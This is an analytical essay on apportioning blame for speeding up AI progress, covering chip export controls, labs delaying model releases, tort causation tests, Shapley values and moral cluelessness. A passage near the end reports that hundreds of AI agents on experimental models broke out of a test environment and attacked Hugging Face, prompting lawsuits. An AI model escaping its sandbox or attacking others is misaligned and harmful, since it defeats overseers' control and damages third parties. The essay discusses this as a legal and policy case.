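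The controls have probably also strengthened China's chip industry, by giving Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. How much this matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. A stronger Huawei would therefore come too late to make a difference if advanced AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2035, the controls may have caused a delay in the 2020s and later undone part of it.

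Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used the second possibility to argue for selling more chips. But it relied on evidence from early 2026 that AI progress had plateaued, and progress has since been very fast.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce and that chips won't be a permanent chokepoint. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* similarly notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed rivals from getting technology but didn't stop them. These are good objections to a policy of keeping China behind forever, but they matter less if the goal is only a delay.

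Beijing also caused some of the shortage by restricting H20s and rationing H200s after the US had allowed their sale. Whether this counts as an effect of the controls depends on whether Beijing would have limited imports even if American supplies had been reliable.

### Delaying China and delaying AI

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States. Slowing down trailing labs doesn't by itself change when the leading lab reaches a milestone.

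Export controls could even bring the milestone forward, because chips Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American labs. If the 1.7 million H100 equivalents missing from China had all gone to the United States, they would have added about 12% to American compute and brought the milestone forward by about five weeks. The true figure is lower, since Nvidia would have ordered more chips from its manufacturers if it had been free to sell to both countries. American labs can also use the efficient methods that Chinese labs publish.

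The controls could delay the first arrival indirectly if they gave American labs enough of a lead to slow down safely and the labs actually slowed down.

### Labs that held models back

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing their first very large language models. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after training ended. Cottier guessed that testing the model and writing the paper took about three of those months, so the paper could have appeared four months sooner. Assuming the same three months for Gopher, he estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner.

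OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, partly out of concern about general AI. An employee told Shevlane that the delay was something the company could do about that concern, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". No rival announced a comparable model in those months, so other labs probably did see GPT-3's results later than they could have. However, OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, about when the GPT-3 paper could have been ready, which revealed much of the reasoning behind the model. OpenAI could also work with GPT-3 itself during the delay.

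The reason for Gopher's delay is less clear. Irving said that DeepMind kept the model's code and weights private to limit the spread of potentially harmful things, and Cottier could only guess that the same concern delayed the paper. GPT-3 was already public, and Naver announced its own model two months after Gopher's paper could have come out. Cottier still thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, in Gopher's case because the paper contained useful lessons about training them.

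OpenAI delayed GPT-4 by six months for safety work, and no rival clearly beat the model for a year after its release. OpenAI would have needed some of those six months anyway to turn the raw model into a product. It also launched ChatGPT halfway through the delay. If OpenAI was waiting to avoid setting off a race, the ChatGPT launch had largely defeated that purpose by the time GPT-4 came out.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training compute and training method, and gave both safety and competition as reasons. Such secrecy can slow rivals whatever the motive, but if a company would have kept the same secrets for profit alone, its concern for safety caused no additional delay.

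Google's caution may have caused more delay than any of these. It announced a capable chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer the public a general-purpose chatbot until March 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT. Its executives worried about false or offensive answers, mostly because these could damage Google's reputation, and a chatbot might also have drawn users away from its search engine.

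If releasing LaMDA publicly would have started the AI boom, Google's caution postponed the boom by about 18 months. At the growth rates from the earlier ChatGPT calculation (3.3-fold a year in the boom, 2.5-fold without it), that delayed later milestones by about four months. The effect was probably smaller, because LaMDA was a weaker product than ChatGPT. Still, blaming OpenAI for starting the boom with a chatbot implies giving Google some credit for not starting it sooner, even if its motives were commercial. Google kept building larger models throughout, and OpenAI eventually released a chatbot of its own.

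Companies and the government each set some of the limits on new models in 2026. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding security flaws, though Anthropic's own staff kept using it. This restriction was voluntary, like Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022.

Later the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or a related model, Fable. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Anthropic deserves no credit for the interruption, which was too short to have much effect on any later milestone.

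Withholding Mythos mainly delays developers that would have trained on its answers, and even they may soon find a substitute. Open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones this year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained.

### A six-month pause that buys two months

Suppose that lab A will reach a milestone on 1 January, lab B on 1 March, lab C on 1 June and a Chinese lab on 1 August. Lab A stops all work for six months, which moves its own date to 1 July. Lab B still gets there on 1 March, so the world gains two months. In general,

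delay to the first arrival = the shorter of the pause and the lead over the next lab

Lab A has gone from two months ahead of Lab B to four months behind, so B now goes first even where A would have been more careful.

| Labs that pause for six months | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 2 months |
| A and B | 1 June | 5 months |
| A, B and C | 1 July | 6 months |

The delay could be longer or shorter than two months. If B had been learning from A's releases, it will need more than two months without them. If B rents A's idle chips, it will reach the milestone sooner. And if A stops releasing models but its researchers carry on, A will still reach the milestone on 1 January without the public knowing.

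Credit for a joint pause is as hard to divide as blame for a race. Suppose A and B both pause, and the world gains five months. If only B had paused, the world would have gained nothing, so A's decision added five months. If only A had paused, it would have gained two months, so B's decision added three. These contributions add up to eight months, three more than the world gained.

Export controls did not delay the first arrival when every lab was racing, but they do when the American labs pause. Suppose that without the controls the Chinese lab would have reached the milestone on 1 May instead of 1 August. A six-month pause by all three American labs would then have delayed the first arrival by only four months instead of six, so the controls account for the other two.

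## How does the law treat a harm that would have happened anyway?

Two labs that pause together can't add up the delays they each caused, and courts face the same problem when several people contribute to one injury. Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman who had unknowingly drunk arsenic went to a hospital, where the doctor sent him home without examining him, and he died a few hours later. The doctor had been careless, but nobody could have given the man an antidote in time, so the hospital was not liable.

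A lab that says its rivals would have released the same model anyway is making the same argument as the hospital. This argument is often a complete defence in law, but it leads to absurd results when two wrongdoers can both use it.

### When two fires meet

In October 1918, after a long drought, fires swept across northern Minnesota in winds of up to 76 miles an hour and burned property belonging to a man named Anderson. He sued a railway, claiming that one of its locomotives had started a fire in a bog near his land. The railway showed that other fires had been burning to the west and northwest. Suppose that the railway's fire and one of the others would each have destroyed the property on its own. Under the but-for test, the railway could avoid liability because the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway. Whoever started the other fire could avoid liability for the same reason,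 and Anderson would get nothing.

The trial judge told the jury that the railway was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial" factor in the damage. The railway wanted the rule from an 1898 Wisconsin case, described in *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co*, in which a railway escaped liability because its fire had merged with one of unknown origin. The Minnesota Supreme Court (1920) refused to adopt that rule and let Anderson's victory stand. But the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the court doubted that the evidence had even raised the question, and a Minnesota statute already made railways liable for the fires they set, whether or not they were careless.

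Many states adopted the phrase "substantial factor", though it gives a jury little idea of how large a factor has to be. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, dropped it from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on injuries. The Restatement keeps the but-for test and adds a rule for cases like Anderson's. If several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause.

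The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more general test in the 1980s, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of events that all happened and that together were enough to produce the harm. The railway's fire, the dry ground and the wind were enough to burn Anderson's property. The dry ground and the wind would not have been enough without the fire, so the railway's fire was a cause. The other fire is not in this set, so it doesn't excuse the railway.

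Under the NESS test, a small contribution can also be a cause. In Barry and Øverland's example, 51 people shovel waste into a lake, and the rising water drowns a man. Suppose that any 50 of them would have raised the water enough to drown him, but 49 would not. Each person belongs to a group of 50 whose work was just enough, so all 51 are causes.

Under the NESS test, an act is a cause of a harm if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that harm. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a case that is difficult for the test. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone would not be, so Claire seems to have caused a death that David caused. Wright answered that the poison was a cause only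 if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that this doesn't help without a definition of "sufficient", which the NESS test lacks.

An AI race can resemble the poisoned tea more than the fires. If a rival is a month from finishing its own model when the leader releases one, the rival is in Claire's position, because its work is under way but has not yet had its effect. A rival that had not started has done nothing that could be part of a sufficient set, so it is not a second cause under either the NESS test or the Restatement's rule. Such a rival may still affect how much the leader owes.

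### Hastening a harm

Everybody dies eventually, so if that were a defence, nobody could ever be guilty of causing a death. Courts therefore treat hastening a death as causing it. At the 1957 murder trial of an English doctor, John Bodkin Adams, the judge told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks or months was just as much murder as cutting it short by years. (The jury acquitted Adams.)

By the same reasoning, a lab that brings a harmful event forward by a month has caused it to happen when it did. The argument that the event would have happened anyway then mainly affects the amount of damages.

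In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a 14-year-old boy in New Hampshire lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electricity company's wire to save himself, and died from the shock. The court held that the damages depended on what would have happened if the wire had carried no current. If the boy would have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for his future earnings and at most something for the pain of the shock. If he would have survived with severe injuries, it owed what he could have earned with those injuries.

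Dillon's approach is close to the way acceleration is measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch brings a milestone forward by four weeks, and that a translator who earns $1,000 a week loses her job when the milestone arrives. Under this approach, the launch cost her $4,000, not the value of the rest of her career. In practice she would probably get nothing, because people generally can't sue over losing work to a better product.

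It can also matter whether the second threat was somebody's wrongdoing. In one English case, a driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot him in the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. The driver still had to pay for the original injury as if the shooting had never happened. But in another case, an employee with an injured back later developed an unrelated spinal disease, and his employer owed him nothing for the years after the disease would have disabled him anyway. Lawyers still disagree about whether the two decisions are consistent. If the first is right, a lab that acted unlawfully might not be able to reduce its damages by showing that a rival did the same soon afterwards.

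### When nobody can tell who did it

In the case of the merging fires, it was clear how the causes combined. The economists van Velthoven and van Wijck distinguish such cases from those in which nobody knows which of several people caused the harm. Courts have sometimes relaxed the normal rules of proof in this second kind of case too.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could show only a 50% chance that it came from each gun, and he needed more than that. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

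The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Decades later, the daughters often couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let a daughter sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother took.

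Market-share liability makes sense for DES because the pills were all alike, so over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. A lab's share of AI sales or computing power is a much worse guide to its effect on timelines, because it doesn't reflect how much of the lab's work others would have done anyway.

English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed in fibres at several firms, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure was responsible. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords held a firm liable if it had wrongfully and materially increased the worker's risk. In *Barker* (2006), it ruled that each firm should pay only in proportion to the risk it had added. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the firms.

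In all of these cases, somebody had already been hurt, but Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over a flood that had not happened yet. He argued that its emissions had helped melt glaciers above his town, raising the level of a lake and putting his house at risk. Because RWE had produced 0.38% of the world's emissions since the Industrial Revolution, he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000.

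The first court dismissed the claim in 2016, partly because the flood risk would have existed without RWE's emissions, according to the law firm Ashurst. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* reports that the judges accepted, on the facts Lliuya alleged, that RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the harm despite other emitters' contributions. RWE argued that its share was too small to matter, but the judges said it should be compared with other contributors' shares. One study ranks RWE 42nd among the world's largest contributors. The judges also thought that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its government permits were no defence.

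Lliuya still lost in May 2025, because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only 1%. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) notes that the court therefore never had to decide how much RWE had contributed to the melting. The court's remarks about liability are not binding, according to Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025).

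Like RWE, a leading AI lab contributes to a worldwide process, mostly by lawful means, and has known about the possible dangers for years. But researchers can estimate RWE's share of emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it. AI labs duplicate each other's work, outbid each other for chips and react to each other's launches, so nobody can put a figure like 0.38% on one lab's share of the speed of AI progress.

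### Dividing one harm between two labs

If courts or critics did want to assign shares, they could use one of two formulas. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an act that was a cause as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every supporter's vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

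Suppose labs A and B both act and a milestone arrives a year early as a result, but either lab alone would have been enough. A's act becomes decisive if we change one thing, B's act, so k is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same goes for B. If both labs were needed, each is already decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, as a participant's average contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive. When either lab, A or B, is enough on its own, whichever arrives first adds all twelve months and the other adds nothing, so each averages six. When both labs are needed, whichever arrives second adds all twelve months, so each again averages six.

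| Method | Either lab was enough | Both labs were needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
| NESS test | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 6 months each | 6 months each |

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Each of the 51 people at the lake has a degree of 1/2, which adds up to 25.5 for one death. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that this measure is meant for comparing different situations, while a Shapley-based value compares the participants within one. Suppose the early milestone needed one company's chips and either of the two labs. The chip company's degree of responsibility is 1 and each lab's is 1/2. The Shapley value gives the chip company eight months and each lab two, which adds up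 to the full year.

Shapley values can also divide the credit for a joint pause. In the earlier example, A's pause alone gained two months, B's alone gained nothing, and the two together gained five. A therefore adds two months if it goes first and five if it goes second, an average of three and a half. B adds nothing if it goes first and three months if it goes second, an average of one and a half. The two shares add up to the five months actually gained, instead of eight.

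*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to cases in which several wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm. Their companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, shows that a weighted version matches the Restatement's two steps for dividing damages, first by causation and then by responsibility. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give potential wrongdoers the right incentives, because the victim receives full compensation under either.

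*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) extends this to harm that passes from one party to another. Its rule splits liability equally among the routes from the source to the final victim, then splits each route's share equally among the parties along it. If a lab's mistake reaches a victim both directly and through a second company, the lab is responsible for all of the first route's share and half of the second's, or three-quarters of the harm.

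These formulas depend on the same counterfactual estimates as everything else. Calculating Shapley values for five labs requires estimating when the milestone would have arrived with each of the 32 possible combinations of labs, including none. The result also depends on which labs are included. If a third lab also did enough to bring the milestone forward, A's share would fall from six months to four, even though A had done nothing differently.

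### Can anyone sue over earlier AI?

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had better safety measures. Hunt alleged that OpenAI had sped up its development of AI while cutting back on safety. The judge dismissed the claims in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Hunt had argued that AI could disrupt jobs, tourism and culture in Hawaii, but the judge found these harms too speculative and too general.

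The judge also saw no reason to think a ban on OpenAI would solve these problems when similar companies could carry on in Hawaii. Hunt argued that acting against a major contributor should be enough, and cited a Supreme Court case about greenhouse gases. The judge answered that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge. Hunt was free to revise most of the claims, and OpenAI repeated its objections that October, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

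A court is unlikely to recognise the early arrival of AI as an injury by itself. A plaintiff would have to wait for something more definite, such as a death or a theft, and then connect it to a lab's earlier decision. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law on carelessness and defective products already has the basic tools for harms from AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) is more critical of that law, because neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent can predict the exact steps it will take, and dividing the fault between them is hard.

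A developer can also argue that somebody else's later act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who deliberately gets around a model's safeguards. But *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that under the Restatement, a later act doesn't excuse the first person if that act falls within the risk that made the original conduct wrongful.

A claim based on acceleration would soon run into this argument. Suppose lab A launches a product, lab B rushes out a competing one, and B's product injures someone. A will say that B chose to rush. The plaintiff would have to show that A's launch was wrongful because it might start a careless race. Before GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned a release could start such a race. That statement would help show that the danger was foreseeable, but not that the launch broke a legal duty.

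Juries may be more willing than scholars to blame developers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found in experiments that people tended to give the developer a strong causal role, which reduced the role they gave the user. In California negligence cases, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this test to a 1991 decision. The state's standard jury instruction also says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Judges leave that sentence out when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm on its own.

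On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken out of a test environment and carried out the attack. A nonprofit had already sued over it, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. California sued under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance in a state court, where the federal rule that stopped Hunt does not apply. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices in question.

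The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims about causation. The first is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. This claim fits the but-for test well, since agents in a secure environment could not have reached Hugging Face. The second is that the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This will be harder to prove, because a slower company might have made the same mistake. In both claims, the state treats OpenAI's haste as a reason for its carelessness and does not treat faster AI progress as the injury.

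OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence on causation. Even if other labs also struggle to control their agents, those agents would not necessarily have broken into Hugging Face in July.

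## How should uncertainty about the effect change the blame?

A court has to find a company liable or not, but everyone else can blame it a little, a lot or provisionally. It seems fair to blame a lab less when nobody is sure that it sped up AI. How much less depends heavily on what people are unsure about: whether a release changed the arrival date of advanced AI at all, how far it moved the date, or whether an earlier date is worse. Someone who says "nobody really knows what ChatGPT did" could mean any of these.

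### A vague estimate is not a small one

Suppose, with invented odds, that a launch has a 50% chance of leaving a milestone where it was, a 40% chance of bringing it forward by three months, and a 10% chance of delaying it by three months, perhaps by alarming regulators. The expected acceleration is

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 months

This figure is already lower because it includes the chance that the launch had no effect. Someone who raised that chance to 75% and halved the other two would expect a shift of only 0.45 months.

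Doubt about the size of the effect, by contrast, is an excuse only if it lowers the average estimate, for instance because the highest estimates turn out to be rumours. Suppose that the 40% chance covers anything from zero to six months, with an average of three. The expected acceleration is still 0.9 months, even though the actual effect could have been one month or five.

A wider range of possible effects can increase the expected harm, even if the average effect stays the same. If harm grows with the square of the months lost, losing three months for certain causes 9 units of harm, while an even chance of losing zero or six months causes 18 on average.

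A small average shift can also matter when the stakes are high. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, losing 0.9 months of research would raise the risk by 0.075 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that increase would amount to six million expected deaths. McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain, but even a tenth of that harm would be 600,000 expected deaths.

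### Foresight, risk and luck

Philosophers disagree about whether blame should follow expected harm. In 1976 Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published papers, both called *Moral Luck*, about people whose standing seems to depend on things they don't control. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. We blame him much more if he kills a pedestrian than if the pavement is empty, although he drove just as badly. Nagel thought we also believe that people deserve blame only for what they control, and he saw no easy way to give up either belief.

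Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander would feel, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Someone who worked on ChatGPT and came to believe that it left the world less time to prepare might feel the same regret without deserving blame.

Suppose the odds above are right for the launch in the example, but a careful person at the company could have foreseen only 0.2 months of acceleration. The table compares how much acceleration each of these views would blame the company for.

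| Blame follows | If the launch changed nothing | If it saved three months | If it cost three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company could foresee | 0.2 months | 0.2 months | 0.2 months |
| The risk it imposed | 0.9 months | 0.9 months | 0.9 months |
| What happened | None | 3 months | None, or credit for 3 months |

Under the foresight view, OpenAI deserves less blame because its employees badly underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be. But a careful person would have allowed for a small chance of enormous success.

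The risk view has to specify what information the odds are based on. For someone who knew every relevant fact, the odds of an acceleration might be zero or one, and the risk would be the same as the outcome. A reasonable standard is what a well-informed outsider could have known at the time.

Judging by outcomes is harder here than with the drunk driver, because nobody will ever see what would have happened without ChatGPT. A critic who judges by outcomes can only average over the possible ones, which again gives 0.9 months. The views could give different answers if new documents came out. For example, Google's launch plans from October 2022 would change how much OpenAI is to blame for what happened, but not for what it could have foreseen.

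It is also debatable whether the 10% chance of a delay should count in the company's favour. A man who fires into a crowd is no less to blame because he might have hit a murderer. If we count only the risk of harm, the figure rises to 1.2 months. Subtracting the possible delay seems fairer for a lab that launched partly to alert the public.

### Would earlier AI be worse?

All of this assumes that an earlier date does harm. The usual reason is that people lose time to prepare. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

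Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the last stretch before AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything, using the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measured values. At full speed, this stretch takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. If the lab instead works only on safety at first, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late while putting its spare compute into safety, the chance can fall to 8%. That is a benefit of 67 percentage points, compared with McAleese's guess of one percentage point for a year of research.

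In Gan's model, slowing down helps only through the research done in the meantime. Some danger accumulates with every month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes from each step to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged unless researchers learn something. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for speed based on the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

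A crude calculation shows how easily the answer changes. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves an expected 80 million people alive today, more than a perfect AI could have saved by arriving a year sooner. If it lowers the risk by only half a point, it saves 40 million. Delay would then do more harm than good if earlier AI would have prevented over two-thirds of that year's deaths, after allowing for the chance that the AI goes wrong. Counting future generations would favour delay, since extinction would prevent their lives too. Bostrom emphasises in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves this consideration out.

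AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists other reasons why speed might be safer, including that faster work now may make progress smoother. If labs hold back while chipmakers carry on, unused computing power builds up, and whoever resumes can make a sudden jump, with little time to notice problems. This argument is a better defence of GPT-3, which used the kind of chips Google already had, than of ChatGPT, which probably affected timelines mainly by attracting money for more chips.

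Another reason on the list is that safety research may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study similar ones. If so, the kind of acceleration matters, because a level shift in 2020 makes that period start earlier without shortening it, while a rate shift that lasts until dangerous systems arrive shortens it. The public may also get an earlier warning from early models, but that helps only if the danger doesn't arrive earlier by as much.

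There may also be less to prepare than people fear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the sceptical view that only alignment has to come first, because an aligned superintelligence could solve our other problems. But Gan's lab needs the extra year for alignment.

### Cluelessness

Because there are serious arguments on both sides, a lab might say that nobody can tell whether accelerating AI was wrong. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

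James Lenman raised the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. Shiller quotes his main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and spares one pregnant woman, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can change who is born later, so almost any act may have vast effects that nobody could predict. If having unpredictable effects were enough to excuse an act, it would also excuse Richard's murder of the other villagers.

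Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that in what she calls simple cases, an act's unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, though not in fact. Ten thousand random effects of equal size, each equally likely to be good or bad, typically leave a net effect about a hundred times as large as any one of them. They cancel in expectation because for every story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does.

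The answer relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours either. That principle produces contradictions when applied carelessly. An unseen book is either red or not, which suggests a 50% chance of red, but if there are ten possible colours, the chance seems to be 10%. Greaves thinks a restricted version is still plainly right for the old woman. Mason argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can reason about what to do without it.

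Other replies don't depend on the principle. Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that we have good reason to expect some patterns of action to turn out better than others. Shiller doubts that most acts have such large effects. If chance is a real part of nature, later chance events may make an act irrelevant to how history turns out, just as shuffling a deck makes it irrelevant which card was on top.

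Greaves accepts that what she calls complex cases are harder. In these, there are reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving away mosquito nets saves children but may also change the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good. Assigning equal probabilities doesn't help, because the arguments on each side are not symmetrical.

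In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019, final version 2021), Mogensen suggests that when the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable person holds a set of probability assignments instead of one. Under the "maximality rule", an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in that set. Someone who cares only about doing the most good may then give either to a charity that distributes mosquito nets or to one that grants wishes to sick children.

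The same reasoning can be applied to the launch. Let p be the probability that earlier AI is worse, and suppose that each month does as much good if it is better as harm if it is worse. Then

expected harm = 0.9 × (2p − 1)

in units of one harmful month. If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.36, and if p is 0.5, it is zero. Doubt about the direction of the effect can therefore remove all of the expected harm, which doubt about its size cannot. If the evidence allows any p from 0.4 to 0.8, the result runs from −0.18 to 0.54, and the maximality rule permits both launching and holding back.

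Mogensen acknowledges that the rule has an odd consequence. Someone might be offered a bet that pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, then a second bet with the terms reversed. Taking both guarantees $5, but the rule can allow them to turn down each in turn. Similarly, a lab that excused its releases one at a time could end up with a series of releases it could not have justified as a single plan.

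Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which act is better and deciding by the effects on everyone else. That favours the mosquito nets, but it helps less with AI timelines, because there we can't tell which act is better for almost anyone alive.

Chappell objects in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that a question can be hard without leaving us clueless. In the philosophers' sense, we are clueless only if nobody could form a reasonable view however carefully they looked, yet we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall. A critic replied in the discussion that someone else might judge that a nuclear war would make the survivors more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over that one. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same about any belief.

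### Is the timing of AI a complex case?

AI timelines meet Greaves's first two conditions. The danger of unused chips and the loss of research time are different kinds of reason, and neither mirrors the other. It is more doubtful that timelines meet the third condition, that there is no clear way to weigh these reasons. Much of the disagreement is about how far a month of safety research lowers the risk, and researchers could learn more about that. But how much weight to give future generations is a moral question that experiments can't settle. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

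Someone may be to blame even if the case is complex. Greaves counts a government's decision to go to war as a complex case, and people still blame governments for reckless wars. A surgeon may be to blame for operating without consent, even if the operation was a reasonable gamble. Bostrom's comparison leaves this problem open, because nobody has asked most of the patients for their consent.

The leading labs also have a weak claim to cluelessness, because they took a view on acceleration. OpenAI listed it among the risks of releasing GPT-4, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to hasten progress in AI capabilities. A company that believed earlier AI was more dangerous can't excuse itself because philosophers are unsure whether it is. It can still argue that its own release did enough good to outweigh the danger.

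### Objections to discounting blame

Reducing blame for uncertainty may reward labs that avoid finding out. OpenAI asked forecasters about GPT-4 and heard that waiting would reduce acceleration. A lab that asked nobody could say it had no idea. The remedy is to judge a lab by what it would have known after a reasonable effort. In the worked example, launching without knowing the effect gives an expected acceleration of 0.9 months. If the lab could learn the effect in advance, and cancelled the launch only if it would speed AI up, the result would be an expected delay of 0.3 months, a difference of 1.2 months. Real forecasts are much less reliable, so the actual benefit of asking is smaller, but a lab can still deserve blame for not trying.

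The discount may also excuse everyone who contributes to a joint harm. Suppose that three labs each have an independent 90% chance of launching, and that any one launch would bring a milestone forward by a year. A lab makes a difference only if both of the others hold back, which has a 1% chance, so its expected acceleration is less than four days. Together, the three labs would be blamed for only about eleven days, although the milestone is almost certain to arrive a year early. Expected difference therefore cannot be the whole measure of blame. Critics also have to consider what the labs did as a group, including whether they helped start the race, and courts have their own rules for dividing such harms.

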